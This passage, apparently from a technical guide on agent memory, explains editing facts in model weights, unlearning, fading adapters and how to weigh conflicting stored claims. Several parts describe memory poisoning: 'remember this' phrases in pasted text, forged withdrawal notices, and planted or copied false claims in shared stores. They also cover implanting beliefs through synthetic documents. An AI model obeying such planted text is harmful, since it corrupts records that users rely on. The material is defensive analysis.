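An attacker may also bypass the appeal procedure. Jarin and colleagues found that phrases such as "remember this" in pasted text raised the share of personal details stored by Copilot from 40% to 65%. They didn't test instructions to forget, but an agent that obeys instructions to remember might obey those too. The agent should therefore treat a line in an email such as "the note about late deliveries has been withdrawn" as, at most, a request for a hearing. It should confirm that the request comes from S, and keep R4 in its history so that the laboratory can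 appeal in turn if S wins with false receipts.

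## Changing facts inside a language model's weights

Suppose S wins its dispute and the laboratory withdraws R4, the note about missed deliveries. If the laboratory has already trained its language model on old purchasing notes, the model may still describe S as unreliable, even though no record in the store does. Expiry dates, retraction notices and appeals act on records, so they don't change the model's weights.

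During training, software measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. A claim about S is then stored only as a tendency to continue certain sentences in a certain way. Many weights contribute to that tendency, and each also contributes to many other claims, so no separate set of weights holds the claim. Nothing links the claim to its source document or that document's date. The model may name a source when asked, but that answer is another prediction from the same weights.

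### How ROME changes one fact

Knowledge editing aims to change one such claim without retraining the whole model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known early method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where the 2019 model GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding noise to the model's representation of the subject ("the Space Needle") cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to 8%. They then restored the internal states one at a time. Restoring one in a middle layer, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered almost half of the lost probability on average. The layer's feed-forward part, which processes each piece of text separately, accounted for most of this effect.

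ROME treats that part of a layer as a store of keys and values. Its first half turns the subject into a list of numbers, the key k. Its second half multiplies the key by a matrix W to produce a value, Wk, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values. If W is the matrix that fits these pairs with the smallest squared error, then

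W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

To insert a new fact, ROME looks for a matrix Ŵ that still fits the old pairs as closely as possible but returns exactly v\* for the key k\*. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and the method of Lagrange multipliers gives

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

where Λ is a column of unknown multipliers. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for K Kᵀ, leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives the edit:

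Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The constraint Ŵk\* = v\* then determines the multipliers:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The edit adds a rank-one matrix, which is one column multiplied by one row. Meng and colleagues estimated C, the covariance matrix of the keys, from Wikipedia text. They computed k\* by averaging the subject's key over short random contexts. For v\*, they searched for a value that made the model give the new answer but barely changed how it completed "The Space Needle is a".

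### Spillover and missed consequences

The same formula gives the effect of the edit on any other key k:

Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The same change applies to every key, scaled by how much the key overlaps with k\*. If C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the scaling factor is the dot product of that key and k\*.

Suppose the edit changes the Space Needle's location in the model from Seattle to Paris. If the first number in a value stands for Seattle and the second for Paris, the edit changes the Space Needle's value from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The keys in this example are invented.

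| Subject of the prompt | Key | Overlap with k\* | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| Another tower in Seattle | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | (−0.8, 0.8) |
| Paris | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | None |

If the other tower's value was also (1, 0), it is now (0.2, 0.8), and the model will probably place that tower in Paris too. The model's list of towers in Paris should now include the Space Needle, but the list stays the same because the key for "Paris" is orthogonal to k\*. Both errors arise because the edit spreads by key similarity, whereas a fact's consequences depend on logic. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations in a model's internal representations.

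A realistic C can reduce the spillover. Take two keys, k\* = (0.8, 0.6) and k = (1, 0), which again have an overlap of 0.8. If the existing keys are concentrated in the first direction, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, k receives only 0.2/0.52, or 38%, of the change. But C contains no information about which facts imply which others. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so "the Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle" and "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

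ROME worked well by the measures in the paper that introduced it. After false facts were inserted into GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of direct prompts and 96% of rephrased ones. For facts about similar subjects, which should not have changed, the right answer was still more probable than the inserted one 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing and 40% after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact). The edited models also made things up. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine.

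Later methods kept the key-and-value picture. MEMIT spreads many edits across several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that should not affect a sample of existing knowledge. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase and colleagues, 2023) cast doubt on the evidence about location by finding that tracing where a model recalls a fact is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

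### Tests of an edit's consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether editing one fact changes only the related facts that should change. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows ROME's average accuracy with GPT-2 on four kinds of question.

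| What the model should now answer | ROME's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nicholas's siblings include Prince. | 26.5% |
| The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's. | 37.9% |
| The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas. | 37.7% |
| Prince's mother is the same as before. | 37.6% |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model could answer beforehand, so neither failed edits nor ignorance explains the low scores. The last row is the most worrying because those answers should not have changed. The key formula may explain why they did. Questions about Prince's mother and about his siblings have nearly the same key, so both receive nearly the whole change, and the new value has to preserve everything else the model knew about him. Edits did carry over to other names for the same subject, with at least 87% accuracy in every setting.

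Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than ROME, by an average of more than 10 points with GPT-NeoX and 29 with LLaMA. Its failures were also safer. In a sample of LLaMA's errors, the model declined to answer in 71% of cases with the fact in the prompt and in 45% with ROME.

Editing methods show the same weakness on newer benchmarks. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical consequences as the hardest kind of ripple effect, and *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) found that editing methods still did significantly better on the edited fact than on related ones.

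### Ordinary questions and a thousand edits

Even success on the edited fact depends on how researchers measure it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct a Llama 2 model's wrong answers, then asked it the same questions in an ordinary way. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% on the usual tests.

The usual tests supply the correct answer piece by piece and ask the model only for the next piece, so one mistake can't lead to another. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". When a Llama 3 model edited with ROME was allowed to finish its answers, the success rate fell from 78% to 56%.

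Many edits in a row did far more damage. After 1,000 successive corrections, the success rate averaged about 10%. ROME and MEMIT finished at 0.2% or less, and a form of fine-tuning did best, at about 40%. On average, the edited models kept only 21% of their answers to unrelated questions. When Yang and colleagues applied MEMIT to five batches of 20 facts, the edits in the first batch worked well at first, then less well after each later batch.

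Under the key formula, small overlaps can add up. Suppose a stored key has an overlap of 0.05 with the key of each later edit, and the changes are similar in size but point in unrelated directions. Their combined effect grows with the square root of their number, so after 1,000 edits it is 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6 times the size of a single edit. That is enough to wipe out the stored fact. Researchers are still working on this problem. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), for example, studies a normalization technique for long series of edits, so the 2025 figures may be too low for the newest methods.

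### Whether an edit is a change of belief

Better engineering may not be enough, because it is often unclear what an edited model should believe. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve open problems, several of which affect stale and retracted claims.

An edit request usually consists of a prompt and a new answer, with no source or evidence. A person who heard that S's solvent was impure would want to know who said so before changing any other beliefs. If a model accepts every edit, an attacker can corrupt it as easily as its owner can correct it.

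Many edits also leave several possibilities open. An edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots doesn't determine whether both are American, both are Canadian or both come from somewhere else. Retraction has the same problem. Discovering that the certificate was forged removes the evidence for R1, the claim that S's solvent is pure enough, but doesn't provide a new answer to insert.

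Confidence is also hard to edit. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80%, or by always writing "I am 80% sure", and changing one may not affect the other. Training on fixed text may also never have taught the model how to revise its beliefs, in which case a little more training on one sentence can't rely on that ability. Since the model learned from many authors who disagree, it may not have a single set of beliefs to edit.

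Hase and colleagues also question the benchmarks, most of which test replacing true answers with false ones, although editing is meant in practice to fix errors. Earlier research had found it easier to introduce a falsehood than to correct a mistake.

To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right beliefs exactly. They generated sentences about 100,000 facts, with known dependencies such as the effect of a person's education on their likely occupation. They trained a small language model on the sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model works out a person's occupation by averaging over the schools they may have attended:

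P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school)

For example, suppose 60% of school A's graduates become architects and 10% of school B's do. If there is a 90% chance that someone graduated from A and a 10% chance that they graduated from B, the chance that they are an architect is 55%. If new evidence raises the chance that they graduated from B to 95%, the chance that they are an architect drops to 12.5%. AGM's all-or-nothing belief sets cannot represent a partial change like this.

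After each edit, the language model gave the new answer to the edited question 100% of the time. When the edit should also have changed a second answer, such as the person's occupation, the model matched the Bayesian answer 1% of the time, down from 97% before the edit. Most of that drop is probably because the model kept its old answer when the right answer changed. The edited model often failed even to confirm that a sentence it had just learned "is true".

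The experiment tested one editing method, a kind of fine-tuning, on a model with only 83 million parameters that was poor at simple logic even before any edits. A larger model might infer more, but it would need to do so when it answers, because the edit itself doesn't change the second fact.

### Training on synthetic documents

Another approach is to include a claim's consequences in the training data. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes many varied documents, such as news reports, textbook passages and forum posts, that all treat the claim as true, and developers train the target model on them. Because the documents mention the claim in many contexts and state some of its consequences, training changes the model's responses to many different keys.

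*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tested how deeply models believe implanted facts. It measured whether a model applies an implanted fact to related problems, including rough numerical estimates several steps removed from it; whether the model keeps the belief when challenged or asked to check its reasoning; and whether it represents the fact internally as it does genuine knowledge. Prompting and direct edits to the weights produced shallow beliefs. Training on synthetic documents often produced beliefs that behaved much like genuine knowledge, but beliefs that contradicted basic facts about the world were fragile and represented differently inside the model.

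Prompting did best in RippleEdits but poorly here, partly because the tests measure different things. RippleEdits tests whether the model can reason from a new fact, while Slocum and colleagues also tested whether it holds on to the fact under pressure. A shallow belief has an advantage for an agent's stored claims, because the agent can drop a claim from the next prompt if it turns out to be wrong. A claim trained into the weights with hundreds of documents will probably be much harder to remove.

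### Undoing an edit

A developer who kept the original weights or a copy of the change can easily undo a single ROME edit and restore W exactly. Undoing an old edit is harder after later ones, because ROME calculates each edit for a matrix that already includes the earlier edits. Suppose the keys of two successive edits have an overlap of 0.8, with C again the identity matrix. If the developer subtracts only the first change, the second fact's value is wrong by 0.8 times that change. To avoid this error, the developer has to undo the edits in reverse order and then reapply the ones worth keeping.

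Someone who downloads a model that another person has edited may have neither the original weights nor a list of the changes. Earlier researchers found that edits tend to concentrate in the largest components of the edited matrix, and deleting those components undoes much of the editing. But this removes useful edits along with harmful ones.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to undo only chosen edits. The method shrinks individual entries within the large components. It learns how much to shrink each entry by comparing the model's answers about the chosen facts with those of a copy without those components. A penalty discourages changes at words other than the subject.

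They made 100 edits and then reversed 50. The table shows three of their tests. The middle columns show how often the model's next word (or piece of a word) matched the original model's on the reversed facts. The last column shows how often it still matched the edited model's on the 50 facts whose edits were kept.

| Model, editing method and data set | Match with original, before reversal | Match with original, after reversal | Other edits preserved |
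|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, CounterFact | 21% | 96% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME, CounterFact | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit, ZsRE | 5% | 41% | 49% |

Reversing one edit at a time usually gave better results. Edits spread over several layers were harder to reverse than those in a single layer. The reversal method requires a list of the edited facts, and Jiang and colleagues did not test the effect of mistakes in that list.

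### Unlearning and retraction

*Machine unlearning* is meant to remove the influence of particular training data, for example because the data were private or dangerous. It overlaps with editing and reversal, but the three have different aims, and none of them is retraction. Suppose a model has learned R1 and someone asks whether S's solvent is pure enough.

| Operation | What the model should answer afterwards |
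|---|---|
| Editing | The new answer that the editor chose |
| Reversal of an edit | Whatever it answered before the edit |
| Unlearning | Whatever it would answer if it had never trained on the data |
| Retraction | The certificate was forged, so the purity is unknown |

Unlearning R1 has the same drawback as deleting its record, because the agent could then accept the forged certificate again.

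Like deletion, unlearning is better suited to leaked passwords and personal data. But current methods may hide information without removing it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in 2024 by retraining "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on similar facts that were not in the retraining. A developer who needs a guarantee should keep such data out of training, because deleting it from the agent's store later won't remove it from the weights.

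### An adapter whose memories fade

Some of these problems come from storing every claim in the same weights. *Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) describes a system that gives each memory a rough address and a lifetime. The system leaves the language model unchanged and stores a user's facts in an *adapter*, a small set of added weights.

The main version of the adapter has 32 columns. Each family of related facts uses two of them, which gives 496 possible pairs. A small controller network decides whether to store a new fact, how strongly to train it in, and which decay constant τ to give its columns. After t days without a new write, the software multiplies a column by

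e^(−t/τ)

The controller chooses τ from five values between 25 and 20,000 days, which correspond to half-lives from 17 days to 38 years. A second adapter learns to answer "Unknown" when the trace of a fact is missing or weak.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested the system on simulated users, with questions about facts that were still valid or had expired. Overall accuracy weights five kinds of fact equally, two of which appear in the table. The retrieval systems keep their records outside the weights. Continual learning trains each fact into an adapter while trying to protect earlier facts.

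| Memory | Overall accuracy | Long-lived facts | Very short-lived facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading adapter | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Retrieval with a manager of similar cost | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Retrieval with a trained manager | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Best continual-learning method | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

The best continual-learning method recalled 82% of valid facts but never answered "Unknown" about an expired one. In a version of the fading adapter that always chose the right columns, using separate decay rates instead of a single rate raised accuracy from 0.48 to 0.60.

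The lead over retrieval shrinks to 0.01, well within the margin of error, when the retrieval system also has a trained manager. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh gave the retrieval system the true lifetime of each fact, it scored 0.64 with a small model and 0.82 with a large one. Knowing how long a fact will last therefore seems to matter more than whether the agent keeps it in weights or in text.

The adapter does poorly on long-lived facts because memories share columns, and a new write replaces the decay constant of every column it uses. If a note about today's lunch shares a column with the user's profession, that column's decay constant may drop from τ = 20,000 to τ = 25. After 90 days the column then keeps 3% of its strength instead of more than 99%. If the system assigned pairs of columns at random, any two facts would have a 12% chance of sharing a column, and ten later facts would have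 a 73% chance of disturbing a given one. Adding 32 columns just for long-lived facts raised recall of still-valid ones from 0.34 to 0.75, but it doubled the adapter's size and made the system worse at recognizing when such facts had expired.

Fading gives a memory in weights something like an expiry date, but the adapter still doesn't record who supplied a fact or what it was derived from. If S's certificate proves to be forged, the adapter has no link to follow from the certificate to R1 or to the conclusions drawn from R1.

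### When a record should override the weights

An external record should normally override the weights when the fact may have changed since training, when it concerns a particular user, supplier or project, or when someone has disputed or retracted it. The agent can check the record's date, source and status, which it can't do for a fact held in the weights. If the store shows that the laboratory withdrew R4 last week, the agent should not call S unreliable because the old note is still encoded in the model's weights.

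The record must still come from a source reliable enough for how the agent will use it. If an anonymous web page contradicts well-established chemistry, the model's training gives the agent good reason to check the page before acting on it. Agreement between a record and the weights is weaker evidence than it seems that the record is correct, because the model may have trained on the same document that the record came from.

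A record can override the weights only if it is in the model's input. The agent should therefore look up the current status of claims about S whenever S comes up, even if the model seems able to answer without the lookup. It should put the current claim in the prompt and leave out the old value unless the question is about the past, since an outdated statement can lead the model to a wrong answer.

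Editing the weights makes more sense for stable facts that a model must use without a search, such as a correction to a widely known scientific constant. Even then, the developer should keep the original weights and an external log with the date, source and reason for every edit. If an edit proves wrong, the log will show what to undo and which later edits to reapply.

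## Weighing stored claims that conflict

Two records in the same store can also conflict. Suppose the purchasing agent is about to order solvent and finds two notes on whether supplier S takes back unopened bottles. The laboratory's purchasing manager wrote 180 days ago that it does, and another agent wrote this morning that it doesn't. Nobody has retracted or appealed either note, so the purchasing agent has to weigh them itself.

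### Checking that the records really conflict

The two notes may not actually conflict. If the other agent meant opened bottles, both are true. "Take back" may also mean a refund in one note and a credit in the other. And if S changed its policy last month, the manager's note was right when written and the new one replaces it.

*MemConflict* (2026), a benchmark for memory systems, distinguishes three kinds of conflict. A *dynamic* conflict comes from a true update, a *conditional* conflict from claims that hold under different conditions, and a *static* conflict from claims that can't both be true. Only static conflicts require the agent to weigh evidence. Some mismatches are just differences in spelling, such as "Kantstr." and "Kantstrasse", an example from *Data Fusion*, Dong and Naumann's (2009) tutorial on combining databases.

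Software can filter out some false alarms. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) count two values as a conflict only if the relation normally has a single value. They estimate this with a score, the number of subjects divided by the number of different subject–value pairs. If 20 suppliers have 20 addresses between them, the score is 1, so two addresses for S are suspicious. If they sell 200 products, the score is 0.1, so two products for S are not a conflict. Khan and colleagues also treat values from the same moment as elaborations of each other, although this would miss a message that contradicts itself.

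### Adding up the evidence

Let r be a report's reliability, the chance that it was right when its author wrote it. If the source is equally accurate either way, a "yes" is r/(1 − r) times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no. By Bayes's theorem, the agent can multiply these ratios for independent reports, or add their logarithms. Starting from even odds,

log-odds of yes = Σ ln(r/(1 − r)) over the "yes" reports − Σ ln(r/(1 − r)) over the "no" reports

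Old reports need a discount first. Let s be the chance that nothing has changed since the report, which the half-life model supplies. If yes and no are equally common, the earlier formula for ageing claims, with a base rate of 1/2, gives a reliability today of

r′ = sr + (1 − s)/2

Suppose the manager's reliability is 0.95 and the other agent's is 0.75. The answer then depends on how often suppliers change their returns policies.

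| Half-life of the policy | Chance of no change in 180 days | Manager's reliability today | Log-odds for yes | Log-odds for no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 25% | 0.61 | 0.46 | 1.10 | No, about 65% |
| 720 days | 84% | 0.88 | 1.98 | 1.10 | Yes, about 71% |

The two reports carry equal weight at a half-life of 212 days. The agent therefore needs only a fair idea of whether such policies usually last longer than about seven months, rather than an exact half-life.

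Reports of the same age need more care, because one change in policy would undermine all of them. Suppose two people, each with a reliability of 0.95, independently said yes 180 days ago, and the half-life is 90 days. The right method is to combine the reports first, which gives 99.7% for yes on the day they were written, and then discount that result once, which gives 62%. Discounting each report before combining them gives 71%, which is too high.

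The reports must also be independent. Suppose the half-life is 720 days, and two more agents copied this morning's note into their own records. If the purchasing agent counts the note and its copies as three separate reports, the log-odds for "no" rise to 3.30. The answer then changes to "no", with a probability of about 79%, because other agents repeated one doubtful note.

### Estimating reliability and detecting copies

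The rule needs a reliability for each source, and usually nobody has measured it. *Truth discovery* methods estimate it from the conflicting data. They rate a source as more reliable when the values it gives are probably true, and a value as more probable when reliable sources give it. The software starts with a guess and recalculates both ratings until they barely change.

Copying can mislead such a method, so Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, added a way to detect it. Sources that share true values may simply both be right. Independent sources seldom make the same mistake, however, so shared errors suggest copying. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, every question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its values. Under their model, each observation then changes the odds of copying as follows:

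| Two sources give | Effect on the odds that one copied the other |
|---|---|
| The same true value | 1.2 times as high |
| The same false value | 400 times as high |
| Different values | One-fifth as high |

If a question has only one possible wrong answer, as yes-or-no questions do, the same calculation gives a factor of 4.2 for a shared error. A shared mistake in an order number would therefore be much stronger evidence of copying than a shared mistaken "no".

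The method gives a source with accuracy A a score of ln(nA/(1 − A)), where n is the number of possible wrong answers. With n = 1, this is the log-odds from the yes-or-no rule. For each value, the software multiplies the score of each source that gave it by the chance that the source did not copy, then adds up the results. In an example from Dong and colleagues, three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being linked, and a copier copies 80% of its values. The software counts them as 1 + 0.68 + 0.46 = 2.14 sources.

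In the solvent example, three "no" notes with that weight still win, at 59%. If the agent is 99% sure of the copying, the three notes count as only 1.25, and "yes" wins at 65%. Recording where each note came from is therefore worthwhile, because a dependency link can establish copying that statistics would only suggest.

Dong and colleagues illustrate their method with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is right about everyone, but two others copied from a source with three errors, so a majority vote gets three employers wrong. The method identifies all five employers correctly and estimates the sources' accuracies as 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%, close to the true values of 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%.

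They then tested it on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, checking the authors of 100 books against the covers.

| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weight sources by accuracy | 79% |
| Discount copies | 83% |
| Do both | 87% |
| Do both, and let similar author lists support each other | 89% |

Popularity was a poor guide to quality, as a vote among only the ten most-copied bookstores got 58% right. In simulations with many copiers, weighting sources by accuracy without checking for copying did worse than a plain vote, because copiers agreed with one another and so looked accurate.

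In a simulation with 25 honest sources, the defence stopped even 1,000 crude copiers from falsifying a single value. But it failed against four attackers who were accurate about everything else and copied only 80% of their values from one another. An attacker who spends months writing true notes to a shared store could therefore insert one false claim.

An agent may also have too few overlapping reports for these statistics. The bookstore method assumes that the facts stay fixed. A companion paper by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, deals with changing facts and out-of-date sources.

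### Merging sets of linked claims

Settling each question separately can leave the agent with answers that don't fit together. Suppose protocol P can run on Monday if and only if the solvent has arrived and the machine is free. Three equally reliable agents report:

| | Solvent arrived? | Machine free? | Can P run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
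| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers break the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls this the *doctrinal paradox*, because lawyers noticed it in courts where several judges vote on linked questions.

No voting rule avoids the problem entirely. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2007 that, for sets of questions linked like these, a rule can meet four modest conditions only if it follows the same source every time. The conditions are that the rule accepts any consistent reports, gives complete and consistent answers, respects unanimity, and decides each question only from the reports on that question. "Believe the most trusted source about everything" is one rule that meets all four.

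*Belief merging* drops the last condition and chooses all the answers together. It takes several sets of beliefs and constraints that the result must satisfy. AGM revision gives priority to new information, but the standard theory of merging treats every source as equally reliable. One common method lists the combinations of answers that the constraints allow, counts how many answers in each combination differ from each source's, and picks the combination with the lowest total across all sources.

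| Arrived, free, can run | Differences from agents 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2, 0, 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |

Three combinations tie here. Merging has removed the contradiction, but the agent still doesn't know whether P can run. Weighting the agents by reliability would break the tie in favour of the most reliable one.

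Other merging methods, called *arbitration*, spread the disagreement more evenly. In the encyclopedia's example, two friends want to give someone a book and a dinner, and a third wants to give neither. The lowest-total method chooses both presents. Arbitration chooses one, which leaves each friend with one unmet wish. Arbitration is sensible for preferences but less so for facts, because a compromise between two reports may be a claim that nobody has evidence for. Under the lowest-total method, a view repeated enough times will always win, so the agent should remove copies before it merges claims.

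### Four simple rules and where they fail

Most software uses a simpler method. Dong and Naumann list rules that database designers apply to particular kinds of data, and each rule works well for the data Dong and Naumann suggest it for.

| Rule | Where it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Newest wins | Addresses | This morning's doubtful note replaces the manager's, although S has kept the same policy for years. |
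| Most trusted wins | Dates of birth, taken from an official register | The manager is more reliable, but S changes its policy every few months. |
| Majority wins | Product ratings | Two of the three "no" notes are copies. |
| Most specific wins | Locations, such as "Leeds" over "England" | "Orders from S under $500 need no approval" was a trial that ended in March, but it beats the current rule that all orders need approval. |

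*FadeMem* (2026) uses a gentler form of "newest wins". A language model compares each new memory with similar old ones. If two conflict, the software weakens the older one, and weakens it more the further apart their dates are. This still favours the newer memory, no matter how poor its source is. It is also easy to exploit, because an attacker who can choose a memory's date can make it the newest.

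*LatticeMind* (2026) uses different rules for different kinds of conflict. When it has to choose between claims, it compares the strength of their evidence, breaks ties by recency, and uses a language model only as a last resort. This protects better against a badly supported new claim. But under such a strict order, even slightly stronger evidence outweighs any difference in age, so the agent would need to discount old evidence before comparing it.

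### How language models choose between sources

If the software passes both records to a language model without a rule for choosing between them, the model applies its own preferences. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of contradictory facts about invented people, places and products. They attributed the facts to invented sources and measured how this changed the models' answers.

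Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. This order is a reasonable starting point, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse it. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

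Most of the models also seldom declined to answer. When Schuster and colleagues offered "can't be answered" as an option, the models' average probability of choosing it ranged from 0.2% to 59%, although they had no basis for choosing either fact without source information. Asking a model which source it trusts is not a reliable test of its behaviour, because in 38 of 195 comparisons a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown.

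*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found that repetition similarly influenced models when they were given real web pages on 1,635 controversial questions. Adding pages that opposed a model's initial answer changed it on 63 to 68% of questions when the pages were distinct, and on 70 to 77% when they were paraphrases of one page. Among the answers that changed, it took slightly more pages on average to change them with paraphrases, so a single paraphrase isn't necessarily more persuasive than a new source. Models also gave more weight to pages that came first.

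The model also could not reliably explain its choice. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which page had most affected its answer, then checked by removing the pages one at a time. The model identified the correct page on 26% of questions. An agent's account of why it preferred one record is therefore weak evidence of the real reason.

Extra context can make a conflict harder to resolve. When Poikarayil and colleagues increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, although the newest statement was always included. All these tests used fairly small or older models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

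### Deciding freshness in code

One response is to have code, rather than the model, choose between conflicting claims. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026), originally titled "Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness", describes such a system. A model lists every retrieved statement that answers the question, along with its order number, and a line of code picks the statement with the highest number.

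They compared three arrangements using GPT-4o-mini and the invented facts in MemoryAgentBench, where the newest statement is always right.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the longest history |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists candidates, then picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists candidates, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

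Moving the final decision from the model into code added only 2 points. Most of the gain came with the separate step of listing candidates, though the direct method also used a different prompt and settings. The revised paper therefore drops the stronger claim that models can't keep track of freshness. When a list had at least two candidates, the final answer was right 95.6% of the time with code and 89.8% with the model.

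Reddy and Challaram still see good reasons to use code, since it applies a known rule exactly and with little compute, and a developer can inspect it, but the rule has to be right. On 45 questions about real changes in chat histories, the system with code answered 26 correctly and the direct method answered 29, a difference that could easily be chance. Code suits version numbers on a price list but is less suitable for the two notes about S, because the newer one may be wrong.

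### When showing the disagreement works better

A system can also leave the conflict unresolved in the store and show it to whoever has to answer. Khan and colleagues tested this with three agents that shared a memory of long conversations. The agents debated each question for two rounds, and a judge gave the final answer. The researchers planted one false claim for each of 122 questions and dated it 30 days after the true one.

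In one version, the store ranked the competing claims and passed along only the top-ranked one. In the other, it passed along all of them, noting each claim's writer, trust score, amount of evidence and whether anything had superseded it. Everything else was the same, including the retrieved records and the prompt length limit.

| | Winner only | All competing claims |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.456 |
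| Planted claims that succeeded | 22 of 122 | 7 of 122 |

F1 measures how closely an answer's words match the right answer. In 16 cases, the planted claim succeeded against the winner-only version but failed against the other version. The opposite happened in one case.

The result depends on the store finding both conflicting claims. Khan and colleagues first limited it to 40 links per question. About three-quarters of the planted contradictions never reached the agents, and the gain on the attacked questions was only 0.084. The gain rose to 0.340 after they raised the limit to 200.

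A filter meant to keep out false claims did more harm than good. It treated claims as trustworthy if they used names already in the store, but all the planted claims used such names and only 53% of the true answers did. The filter rejected at most 3 of the 122 planted claims. It also marked true records as superseded, and answer quality fell by 0.075.

The winner-only version was a weak baseline, though, because it ranked newer claims above more trusted ones, and every planted claim was newer than the truth. The experiment therefore shows that disclosure beats a poor rule, and a store that weighed age and reliability together might close much of the gap. The planted claims also came from a writer outside the debate, which may have made them easier to spot. All the tests used one model, gpt-oss-120b. Giving the agents the entire conversation still worked best, at about 13 times the cost.

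These findings seem to contradict the tests in which an outdated record misled a model that could also see the current one, but the cases differ in whether anyone knows which record is right. If the client has confirmed a new budget, the agent should leave out the old figure, which can only confuse the model. The agent should show both claims, with their dates and sources, when the conflict is still open, because hiding one would remove evidence that the model needs. It should also count copies of the same claim only once.

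### Keeping both claims, asking, or finding a safe action

Some conflicts have no single answer. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built 541 such conflicts around 40 invented people. In some, a preference depends on a situation the user hasn't mentioned. In others, a habit keeps changing, or sources disagree and nobody knows which has authority. The agent can commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, wait, or suggest a trial that the user can reverse, but no fixed rule suited every case.

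When conflicting claims may each be right under different conditions, the agent should keep both and store each with its condition. If a user likes quiet restaurants for work and lively ones with friends, deleting either preference would lose accurate information. Yang and colleagues found that memory systems often kept the subject of such records but lost the context, date or source that explained the difference.

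The agent should also keep both claims while a real dispute between them is open. In Qin and Lu's tests, P-Mem recorded both conflicting reports and flagged the conflict every time. Graphiti kept both reports valid in only 11% of cases, so it usually picked one before there was any evidence to favor it. When a later check settles the dispute, the agent should save the decision so that it doesn't weigh the same reports again.

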